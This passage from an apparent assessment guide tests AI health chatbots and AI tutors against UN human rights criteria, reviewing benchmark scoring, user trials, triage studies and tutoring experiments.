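A relativist can argue from General Comment 14 itself. The Committee wants services to respect the culture of peoples and communities, and accepts that exactly how the criteria apply depends on local conditions. It also notes that in indigenous communities, a person's health is often linked to that of the whole society. A girl who has not undergone the practice may be unable to marry, a harm that a foreign company could easily overlook. On this reading, the community should decide what counts as harmful, and the chatbot should help the mother carry out her decision as safely as possible.

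A universalist can reply that the Committee lists individuals before communities among those whose culture services must respect. The right to health includes control over one's own body, and an eight-year-old cannot consent to losing part of her body. Acceptable services must also improve the health of those concerned, in this case the daughter. Members of a culture also disagree with each other, and deferring to "the community" may mean siding with its most powerful members against its girls.

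The texts settle this case in favour of the universalist. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says States must work to abolish harmful practices, including female genital mutilation, early marriage and the preferential feeding of boys. A State that fails to discourage harmful traditional practices violates its duty to protect. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, which binds nearly every State, also requires measures to abolish traditional practices that damage children's health.

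The chatbot should therefore not explain how to carry out the procedure or present it as one option among several. It should explain the dangers and the local law, and suggest someone who speaks the mother's language and works with families in her position. It should still speak to her respectfully and not call her cruel. If the girl has already undergone the procedure and is bleeding, emergency care comes first. General Comment 14 does not settle whether the service should alert child protection authorities. National law may require it, but other mothers might stop asking the chatbot for advice if the service reports families.

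The relativist has a stronger case on practices the Committee does not name. States should not impede traditional healing and medicines, so a chatbot that dismisses every herbal remedy would fail on acceptability. It should accept a harmless tea for a cold but warn against replacing insulin with herbs.

Abortion is more disputed. UN Geneva (2010) summarised a discussion held before the Committee wrote General Comment 22. Speakers complained that customs often nullify sexual and reproductive rights. Another view was that the Committee should not legalise abortion "through the backdoor". In the comment, the Committee called on States to liberalise restrictive abortion laws. An assessor who relies on that passage should present it as the Committee's interpretation, not as binding law.

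### Parents' convictions and the aims of education

Under article 13(3) of the Covenant, States must respect parents' liberty to ensure that their children's religious and moral education follows their own convictions. Article 13(1) directs education towards aims that include the full development of the personality, respect for human rights, and understanding among ethnic and religious groups. Suppose a State school gives every pupil an AI tutor and one family asks for three changes:

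- They want their daughter to skip lessons that teach the country's majority religion as true. The school must agree, because the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts such teaching in public education only if families can have exemptions or alternatives without discrimination.
- They want her to skip a history lesson that describes several religions. The school may refuse if the lesson is objective and respects freedom of conscience and expression.
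- They want the tutor to teach her that another ethnic group is inferior. The school must refuse, because this contradicts article 13(1).

The case for deferring to parents is stronger than it appears from the third request. The Covenant makes parents' choice of a private school subject to minimum standards, but sets no such condition on their liberty over religious and moral education. The Committee notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes the same liberty, in an article that States cannot suspend even in a public emergency. An AI tutor also makes exemptions easy, because the school can change one pupil's lessons without disrupting the class.

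The Committee applies the aims in article 13(1) to all education, public or private, formal or informal, which would include a religious tutoring app used at home. Ensuring that education follows these aims is a core obligation, and the student's best interests are a primary consideration. Parents' approval of what a school teaches counts only "in appropriate cases", a phrase the Committee does not define.

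Parents can choose religious teaching or refuse it, but they cannot choose education that conflicts with the aims in article 13(1) of the Covenant. General Comment 13 does not set the age at which a pupil's own wishes should prevail. Sexuality education is also difficult because parents may see it as moral education, while the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reads the Covenant as giving people a right to scientifically accurate, age-appropriate sexuality education. By analogy with religion, a school could teach the facts to everyone and offer exemptions from lessons that promote a particular moral view.

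An assessor can test this by creating a pupil's account, applying the exemption and checking that the pupil gets an alternative lesson and loses no marks. The assessor should then pose as a 16-year-old and ask the tutor a factual question about contraception. General Comment 22 recognises adolescents' right to evidence-based information on contraception, so a parental setting that blocks such questions is much harder to defend than one that removes a lesson on sexual morality.

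## Checking the quality of health information

Quality, the last of the four criteria, requires health services to be "scientifically and medically appropriate and of good quality". A health chatbot's advice must therefore agree with the medical evidence, suit the person asking and lead them to the right care. The third requirement is the hardest to test, because a chatbot can do well on medical questions and still mislead its users.

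### What stands in for skilled staff and approved drugs

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires skilled personnel and approved, unexpired drugs. A chatbot has no staff or drugs of its own, so an assessor has to find substitutes that serve the same purposes. The substitutes below extend the Committee's wording by analogy.

| Committee's example | What it gives patients | Nearest substitute for a chatbot |
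|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs | Someone independent checked the product before they used it | Approval as a medical device |
| Skilled personnel | A qualified person gives the care and answers for mistakes | Clinicians who supervise the service under their professional standards |
| Unexpired drugs | The product still works as it did when someone checked it | Current guidelines, and new tests after each change of model |

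Many companies ask doctors to help write or grade tests of their chatbots. This can improve a chatbot, but it doesn't make the doctors responsible for its answers as they are for their own patients. When a chatbot has neither device approval nor clinical supervision, published testing is the main evidence of its quality, and the value of that testing depends on who did it and how.

### When a chatbot needs approval

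In the United States and the European Union, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. US law treats software as a device if the maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but the exemption for decision support does not cover software for patients. A company can therefore offer a chatbot as a source of general information without prior review by the Food and Drug Administration, but would probably need that review to sell the same model as a tool for diagnosing asthma.

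The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from a product's intended purpose, which includes what the maker says in its advertising. If software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body generally has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices, but these do not apply yet. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose can fall outside the device rules.

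What companies say about their health chatbots differs from how people use them. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health partly to recommend how urgently users should see a clinician. They argue that consumer health tools work as triage services in practice, even with a disclaimer, and may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. An assessor should record both the chatbot's approval status and the tasks people use it for. Operating without approval may be lawful, but it means that no regulator has vouched for the advice.

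### Graded test conversations

The cheapest way to check quality is to give a model written cases and grade its answers. OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known example. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, most of which a model had generated. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. The score for a conversation is:

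Score = points earned / total of all positive points

The final result is the average over all conversations, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100 percent. In this invented example, a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 10 | No | Yes |
| Explains the possible causes | 7 | Yes | No |
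| Asks about medicines | 5 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain words | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 25 | 15/25 = 60% | 13/25 = 52% |

Answer A scores higher even though the user could die if she relied on it. The formula adds up the points for all the criteria, so an answer's strengths can make up for a fatal omission. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test set of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, instead requires an answer to meet a minimum number of criteria. An assessor who uses HealthBench should look separately at the criteria on emergencies and dangerous advice.

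HealthBench Professional, a newer set, covers the work of clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that doctors had with a chatbot. OpenAI's results from April 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, were:

| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
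| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The company that built the test also makes the winning product, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The 11-point difference between the first two rows shows how much a product can add to the same model. Answer length can also influence automated grading, so *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of tests from November, reports a score that adjusts for it.

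A chatbot that beats doctors on HealthBench Professional is not necessarily better than seeing a doctor. The doctors in the test wrote replies for a grader to compare with a list, without examining a patient. The questions also came from clinicians, who know which details matter and can spot a bad answer, so the test is weaker evidence about a service that patients use alone.

### When ordinary people use the chatbot

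*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial of LLMs with users who are not clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

Each participant read up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios. For each one, they chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

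On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

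The transcripts show where the information got lost.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people told the chatbot too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information needed for a correct answer, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The second loss occurred after the chatbot had suggested a correct condition. It suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the correct ones.

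Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on licensing-exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of their users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results on naming conditions were unrelated to the human results.

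The trial has limits. Participants were imagining an illness, without the fear or pain that might affect how careful a real patient is. Naming a condition also matters less than getting the right care, and on that measure the chatbots were no worse than the usual sources. The control group could use good public health websites in its own language, which many people elsewhere can't.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether users will benefit. Assessors should still copy the study's design, because a better model does not by itself make users describe their symptoms fully.

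A better chatbot could ask for what is missing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and a clear medical case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the final diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone for 66 of 80 new patients. Most test sets give the model a case that someone has already organized, so they don't test history-taking.

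Newer products do ask questions. In the audit by Pu and colleagues, ChatGPT Health asked for more information in 91 percent of its answers, compared with 54 percent for the same model through the API. Each conversation ended after one answer, so the audit could not show whether the questions were the right ones or how the chatbot would have used the replies.

### Use in clinics

Studies in clinics come closest to showing whether AI improves care, but they usually test tools for clinicians rather than services that patients use themselves. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made about 16 percent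 fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Their patients were not significantly more or less likely to report feeling better than the other clinicians' patients.

These reductions are relative. If clinicians made diagnostic errors in 25 of every 100 visits without the tool, a 16 percent reduction would leave 21. OpenAI helped run the study of its own model, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat it.

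The result is encouraging for a ministry that wants to support its clinicians, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is good enough for patients to use at home. In Nairobi, a trained person examined the patient, entered the details and decided whether to follow the advice. Even trained users don't always benefit from AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays and another in which it helped doctors only marginally with diagnosis, although the AI did better alone in both.

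### Emergency advice

A wrong answer matters most when someone needs urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026, using 60 written cases. For each case, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers varied each case in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms, and obtained 960 answers.

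In the study's headline result, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of answers about emergencies (33 of 64), telling people to see a doctor within one or two days when they needed an emergency department. But those 64 answers came from only four cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check, it made no such errors in 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. The study therefore found a serious weakness in emergencies that develop gradually, but the 52 percent figure is not a failure rate for emergencies in general.

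Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test itself produced part of the result. It made the chatbot answer with a letter and forbade it to ask questions. They gave the original 60 cases to six other models, changing the format but keeping the facts the same. For the four emergency cases, the share of answers with too little urgency was:

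- 17 percent with the original wording and format;
- 21 percent when the case read like a patient's message but the model still had to choose a letter;
- 50 percent when the model could answer such a message in its own words.

In the last group, every error was advice to see a doctor the same day. Graders had to place this advice on a scale that offered "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". Sixty percent of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient should check or report. Real users could reply, but the test ended after the answer.

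The critique weakens the 52 percent figure, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health performs well, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product, which was unavailable in their region. Advice to seek same-day care can also be too slow for a severe asthma attack. An assessor should let the chatbot ask questions, have a tester answer them from a script, and ask emergency doctors to judge the final advice.

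Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a failure that did not depend on choosing a letter. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs users to a US crisis line, but it appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. Normal results do not make such thoughts less dangerous, so omitting the banner is a clear failure of quality.

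The most recent test is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which asked the public web versions of three general chatbots 150 questions each in July 2026. The questions were about breathing problems and lung disease, and a third of them described emergencies. Two lung specialists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

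| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies given too little urgency | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |

The last row represents 4, 8 and 11 errors on 50 emergency questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. The rates also do not measure how often ordinary users get dangerous advice, because the researchers deliberately included far more emergencies than people normally ask about. But all three chatbots missed some emergencies, which the overall scores would not have shown.

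Recommending more urgent care than a person needs is also a fault. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but chose the right level of care in only 45.5 percent of 112 answers.

### Why one answer per question misleads

In Bean and colleagues' trial, two people sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

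In Pu and colleagues' September 2026 audit, repeated answers to the same question also differed in the levels of care they named. On average, two answers from the same route shared between 69 and 75 percent of the levels that either mentioned. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, two answers shared only about 17 percent of their cited pages, so an assessor who checks the sources for one answer will have checked few of those the next user sees.

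These overlaps do not measure error, since one answer might mention self-care and a routine appointment while another mentions only the appointment, and both could be safe. Xiao and colleagues had doctors compare the clinical content of two answers to each question, given about ten days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent for 94.0 percent of questions, Gemini for 89.3 percent and Grok for 84.7 percent. Some of the changes may reflect updates the companies made between rounds.

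Asking a chatbot each question once can give a fair estimate of its average accuracy, but it does not show the pattern of errors. A chatbot that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly may always fail on the same 10, in which case the deployer can fix those topics, or it may fail one time in ten on every question, in which case users could get a wrong answer on any topic.

A single run is also likely to miss a rare but dangerous answer. If a chatbot gives bad advice with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is:

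Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 10 percent of the answers to a question, asking once has a 10 percent chance of finding it, and asking three times has a 27 percent chance. It takes 29 runs to reach 95 percent. An assessor can ask most questions three or four times, as *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) did in a test of how chatbots find medical studies, and keep the 29 runs for questions where one bad answer could be fatal.

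### Google's framework and the Committee's criteria

*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's method for testing health and wellness AI. The table compares the method's five principles with the four-part test. The comparison is approximate because Google did not design its principles to apply human rights law.

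| Google's principle | What the people grading answers consider | Closest part of the four-part test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | How likely and how serious is harm if the user acts on the answer? | Quality, and improving health under acceptability |
| Helpfulness | Is the answer useful, and can the user act on it? | Improving health, in part |
| Accuracy | Are the facts right, and does medical consensus support them? | Quality |
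| Relevance | Does the answer deal with the whole question? | Information accessibility, in part |
| Personalization | Does it use personal data correctly, in a suitable tone and without bias? | Acceptability and non-discrimination |

The safety question is especially useful because it covers the consequences of an answer, and a true but incomplete answer can be more dangerous than a small factual error. Google had 15 clinicians and scientists judge safety, and 18 people without specialist knowledge judge qualities such as helpfulness. Agreement between graders rose from 0.05 without written guidelines to 0.75 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An assessor who gives doctors no written guidelines for grading answers may therefore mostly measure differences between the doctors.

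The non-specialist graders were aged 20 to 40 and had university degrees, so their grades could not show whether an older person who left school early would understand the answers. Google also tested its system in stages. More than 13,000 people used Insights explorer, an experimental Fitbit app feature that explains users' health data, and many said they did not know what to ask. Graders who are given a list of questions would not find that problem.

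Google's five principles cover the answers much better than the conditions of the service. Insights explorer was open only to US adults with a paid Fitbit subscription and an Android phone. This limits availability and economic accessibility, which the principles don't cover. They don't cover confidentiality either, although the paper discusses privacy as a challenge. Developers also choose their own targets under the framework, so two products could meet it at different levels of safety. The framework is best used as instructions for testing quality within the four-part test, not as a replacement for that test.

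### Disclaimers and uncertainty

A disclaimer describes the service, for example by saying that it does not replace a doctor, while a statement of uncertainty describes the answer. Suppose a user asks about a painful calf after a long flight. "I am not a doctor" doesn't help her decide what to do. "This may be a strained muscle, but a blood clot can feel the same, so have it checked today" tells her what is unknown and what to do about it. A good answer would also tell her to call an ambulance if she suddenly becomes breathless.

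Xiao and colleagues note that a disclaimer does not remove the risk if the main recommendation is unclear or wrong. Counting disclaimers is therefore a poor test of safety. Pu and colleagues counted answers in which the model used "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit its own role. With GPT-5.3, these statements appeared in 10 percent of answers through the API, 6 percent in ChatGPT and 0.8 percent in ChatGPT Health. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 42 percent through the API and about 25 percent in ChatGPT. The count missed other kinds of warning, and nobody has shown that the answers with more of these phrases were safer.

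Users may also take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. One participant in Bean and colleagues' trial explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". An assessor can collect the answers that sound certain and check how many are right. If a chatbot sounds equally certain whether or not it is right, its tone misleads people. A chatbot that attaches a warning to every answer has the opposite fault, because users will learn to ignore the warnings.

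### What a pass should be compared with

Most of these results describe systems that companies have since replaced or updated.

| Evidence | Systems tested | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in 2024 | Superseded |
| Penda Health study | A tool based on GPT-4o | Superseded model |
| HealthBench Professional scores | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and others in April 2026 | Mostly superseded |
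| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health in early 2026 | Product changed since |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others in early 2026 | Mostly superseded |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in April, ChatGPT Health in August 2026 | GPT-5.4 had left ChatGPT by August |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 | Newer versions exist |

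An assessor can reuse the methods but needs new results for the current version. The assessor also needs a standard for judging those results, which a percentage alone does not provide. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an accuracy of 89.11 percent on 50 cases, half of which needed an emergency department. A chatbot that sent everyone there would have scored 50 percent on these cases, and 90 percent on a set where 90 percent of the cases were emergencies.

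Human performance on the same task is a better guide than a fixed standard. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses matched the doctors' triage level for 53.1 percent of children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1 percent and Grok 3 for 47.0 percent. The nurses and both chatbots would have failed a 95 percent standard. But the doctors' decisions were the reference, so the study could not show when the doctors were wrong. A parent typing at home also might not get results as accurate as ChatGPT 4o's in the study.

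To measure a chatbot against its comparator, an assessor can compare people who use it with similar people who use their normal sources, as Bean and colleagues did. A chatbot that beats its comparator can still fail, however. Prince and colleagues warn that poor care may be worse than none because it can lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment, and they argue that standards of health should not be lower in poorer countries.

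The second comparison should therefore be with what a competent clinician would advise in the same situation, with separate limits for dangerous errors. Before testing, local clinicians could decide which warnings an answer must never omit and how many missed emergencies they would accept from a telephone triage nurse. The chatbot should meet the same limit on the same cases. If it passes on questions about colds but fails on chest pain, the deployer can keep it for colds and send people with chest pain straight to a human service, provided tests show the chatbot can tell the two apart.

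## Checking AI tutoring against the education version

An assessor who uses the education version has to judge whether an AI tutor is of good quality and adaptable by what happens to the pupil, because a tutor can give a correct answer without teaching the pupil anything. For a health chatbot, a correct answer is most of what it needs to provide.

### What good quality means in education

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights considers the full development of the human personality "perhaps the most fundamental" of the aims in article 13(1) that teaching has to serve. Another aim is to enable everyone to take part effectively in a free society. By analogy, an AI tutor falls short if it raises a pupil's marks but leaves her unable to work without it.

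These aims are too broad to score directly. An assessor can look for narrower signs of development, such as whether a pupil can solve a new problem alone, explain why her method works and keep trying when she is stuck. Exams usually test the first better than the other two.

The student's best interests are a primary consideration in applying every criterion, and they may differ from what the student or the company wants. Late in the evening, a student may want all the answers so that she can finish her homework, while the company may want her to keep chatting. It is probably best for her to understand one problem properly and go to bed.

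### What a tutor should do

The five behaviours below extend General Comment 13 by analogy, since it contains no rules for tutors. An assessor can check each behaviour with an invented pupil.

| Behaviour | Basis in General Comment 13 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the error | Adaptability | Enter the same wrong answer with two different workings and see whether the help differs |
| Give hints before answers | Aims of education | Demand the answer several times without trying the problem |
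| Withdraw help as skill grows | Aims of education, best interests | Solve several similar problems correctly and see whether the hints stop |
| Match the curriculum | Relevance, State minimum standards | Compare the topics and methods with the syllabus for the pupil's year |
| Involve a teacher | Best interests, trained teachers | Stay stuck, or mention a serious problem at home, and see whether a teacher finds out |

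Shaheed warns that a "tutor-bot" comes between pupils and teachers who know them and their circumstances. One remedy is to show teachers what happens in the sessions. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a conceptual paper on primary mathematics, recommends that teachers read the chat logs to judge how well pupils are reasoning and to plan lessons. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, found that AI could support learning when it was designed not to supply answers and to follow clear rules for escalating problems.

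A teacher's involvement helps only if the teacher stays engaged. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a draft paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkish private schools, according to FutureEd. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks teachers may be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own.

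### One algebra problem, two tutors

Suppose a 13-year-old is solving 2(x + 3) = 14. She multiplies the x by 2 but not the 3, so she writes 2x + 3 = 14 and gets x = 5.5.

The first tutor gives her the answer, showing that 2x + 6 = 14, so 2x = 8 and x = 4. The lines are all correct, and she gets full marks for copying them. On the next problem, 5(x + 2) = 35, she writes 5x + 2 = 35 and has to ask for help again because she has never had to find her mistake.

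The second tutor asks her to put 5.5 back into the original equation. She gets 17 instead of 14, so she knows something is wrong. The tutor then asks how she reached her second line, since the error could be a slip or a misunderstanding. She replies that the 2 belongs to the x. The tutor asks her to imagine two bags, each holding x sweets and 3 toffees, and to count the toffees. She answers 6, corrects her line and finds that x = 4.

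On 5(x + 2) = 35, the second tutor only reminds her to check her result, and she gets x = 5. It gives no help with the third problem unless she makes a mistake. Afterwards it reports to her teacher that she had been multiplying only the first term in the bracket. The teacher may find that half the class does the same.

The second tutor takes longer, so a deployer counting completed problems per hour would prefer the first. But a tutor can also give too little help. If the girl is still stuck after two or three hints, it should work through a similar equation in full and then let her return to her own. It should also accept other correct methods. If her school teaches pupils to divide both sides by 2 first, giving x + 3 = 7, the tutor should build on that.

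### How to read an effect size

Researchers use different tests to measure learning, so they often convert the results into standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely scores are spread:

Effect size = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation

Suppose pupils without AI average 50 marks, pupils with AI average 55, and the standard deviation is 20. The effect size is 5/20, or 0.25 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. If the standard deviation were 10, the same five marks would be 0.5 SD, so the same gain can produce a larger effect size in a trial where pupils have very similar scores.

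For comparison, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomized trials of educational programmes, and an average of 0.29 SD for structured tutoring by people.

### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known warning about AI tutors comes from a high school in Türkiye. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 pupils used either no AI or one of two tutors based on GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, says the sessions covered about 15 percent of the mathematics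 curriculum in each of three grades. A separate review of the design, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning: A Simulated Randomized Control Trial*, describes four 90-minute sessions in 50 classrooms.

| Group | Practice marks with AI, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Almost the same |

The 17 percent is a relative figure, so if pupils without AI averaged 30 marks out of 100, GPT Base users would have averaged about 25. Contractor and Reyes convert the exam results to −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor.

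An assessor who saw only the practice marks would have rated both tutors highly. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised without AI. The experiment therefore supports giving hints rather than answers, but it does not show that GPT Tutor improved learning. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) also warns that tools which supply direct answers can improve pupils' work without improving their learning.

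Other experiments mostly support giving hints. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some users of the same AI tool towards learning from it, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of them, those users scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In one of the other two, a tutor designed to guide students taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in questions less often but didn't raise their exam scores. An assessor therefore can't assume that a "study mode" teaches better because it withholds answers.

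Models newer than GPT-4 may not remove the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of the models, even though ChatGPT-4 beat ChatGPT-3.5 on reasoning tests. A more accurate model could even make copying more tempting.

### Trials in which people guided the AI

Some of the more encouraging results come from programmes in which teachers or tutors worked alongside the AI. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a World Bank programme in Nigeria in which first-year senior secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, to learn English. Teachers guided the pupils in 12 after-school sessions over six weeks in 2024.

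The headline gain was 0.31 SD, but the test also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, according to the paper's abstract. Pupils who used Copilot every week would learn more about both. Contractor and Reyes report gains of 0.24 SD in English alone and 0.21 SD on the school's regular end-of-term exam for the 759 pupils in their comparison. The exam result is the most useful of these because the school would have held the exam anyway. An assessor should still ask whether the comparison group had as many extra hours of teaching, since after-school lessons may help without any AI.

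In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi report a small, exploratory trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Pupils got help through written chat, either from human tutors or from Google's model supervised by experienced teaching staff. Those helped by the supervised model solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those helped by human tutors alone. The trial tested the AI and its supervisors together, so the result would not carry over to a school that used the AI without supervisors.

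*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports Google's larger trial, run with the organisation Fab AI in Sierra Leone. It enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Half the classes were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons for eight weeks, while the rest had their usual lessons. All the teachers received the same training, so training alone could not explain any difference between the groups. In each AI lesson, the teacher set the aims, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Guiding questions appeared in 76.4 percent of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2.1 percent.

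The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 SD more than the others, with a 95 percent interval of 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anything from very small to large. The report equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which implies that pupils in such countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year. The "extra years" figure therefore reflects slow normal progress on tests as much as the tutor's effect, and it doesn't mean that pupils covered a year's curriculum in eight weeks. Jaiyeola's Nigerian press article, *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks*, used a similar conversion to report 1.5 to 2 years of schooling.

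Developers may also choose the more flattering figure. On a product page, Google Cloud advertises 1.8 to 2.5 years of extra progress in Sierra Leone. That figure applies to pupils who completed at least 12 hours with Gemini, who made up 69 percent of the AI classes. The average effect across everyone in those classes is a better guide for a ministry, because some of its pupils will also miss lessons.

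### Trials in which learners used AI alone

The largest of the recent trials, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), involved young adults rather than schoolchildren. Its 2,383 participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23, were practising for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. They were randomly assigned to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, a human expert or unrelated videos, and all took an unaided test before and after the session.

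Pupils of the AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than people who watched the videos, or one or two extra correct answers out of 27. The average AI tutor did 0.58 points worse than the human tutors, with a 90 percent interval from 2.18 points worse to 1.03 points better. The researchers had decided to call the two equivalent if the whole interval was within 4.09 points of zero. The results met that standard for the two parts of the test combined and for the mathematics part, but not for the verbal part.

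The result is strong evidence that current AI can teach motivated adults for an hour. It does not show whether they remembered the material the next day, because the second test came right after the session. Computing cost about seven cents an hour for the cheapest tutor and about $21 for the most expensive, but neither figure includes a device, a connection or a teacher's time.

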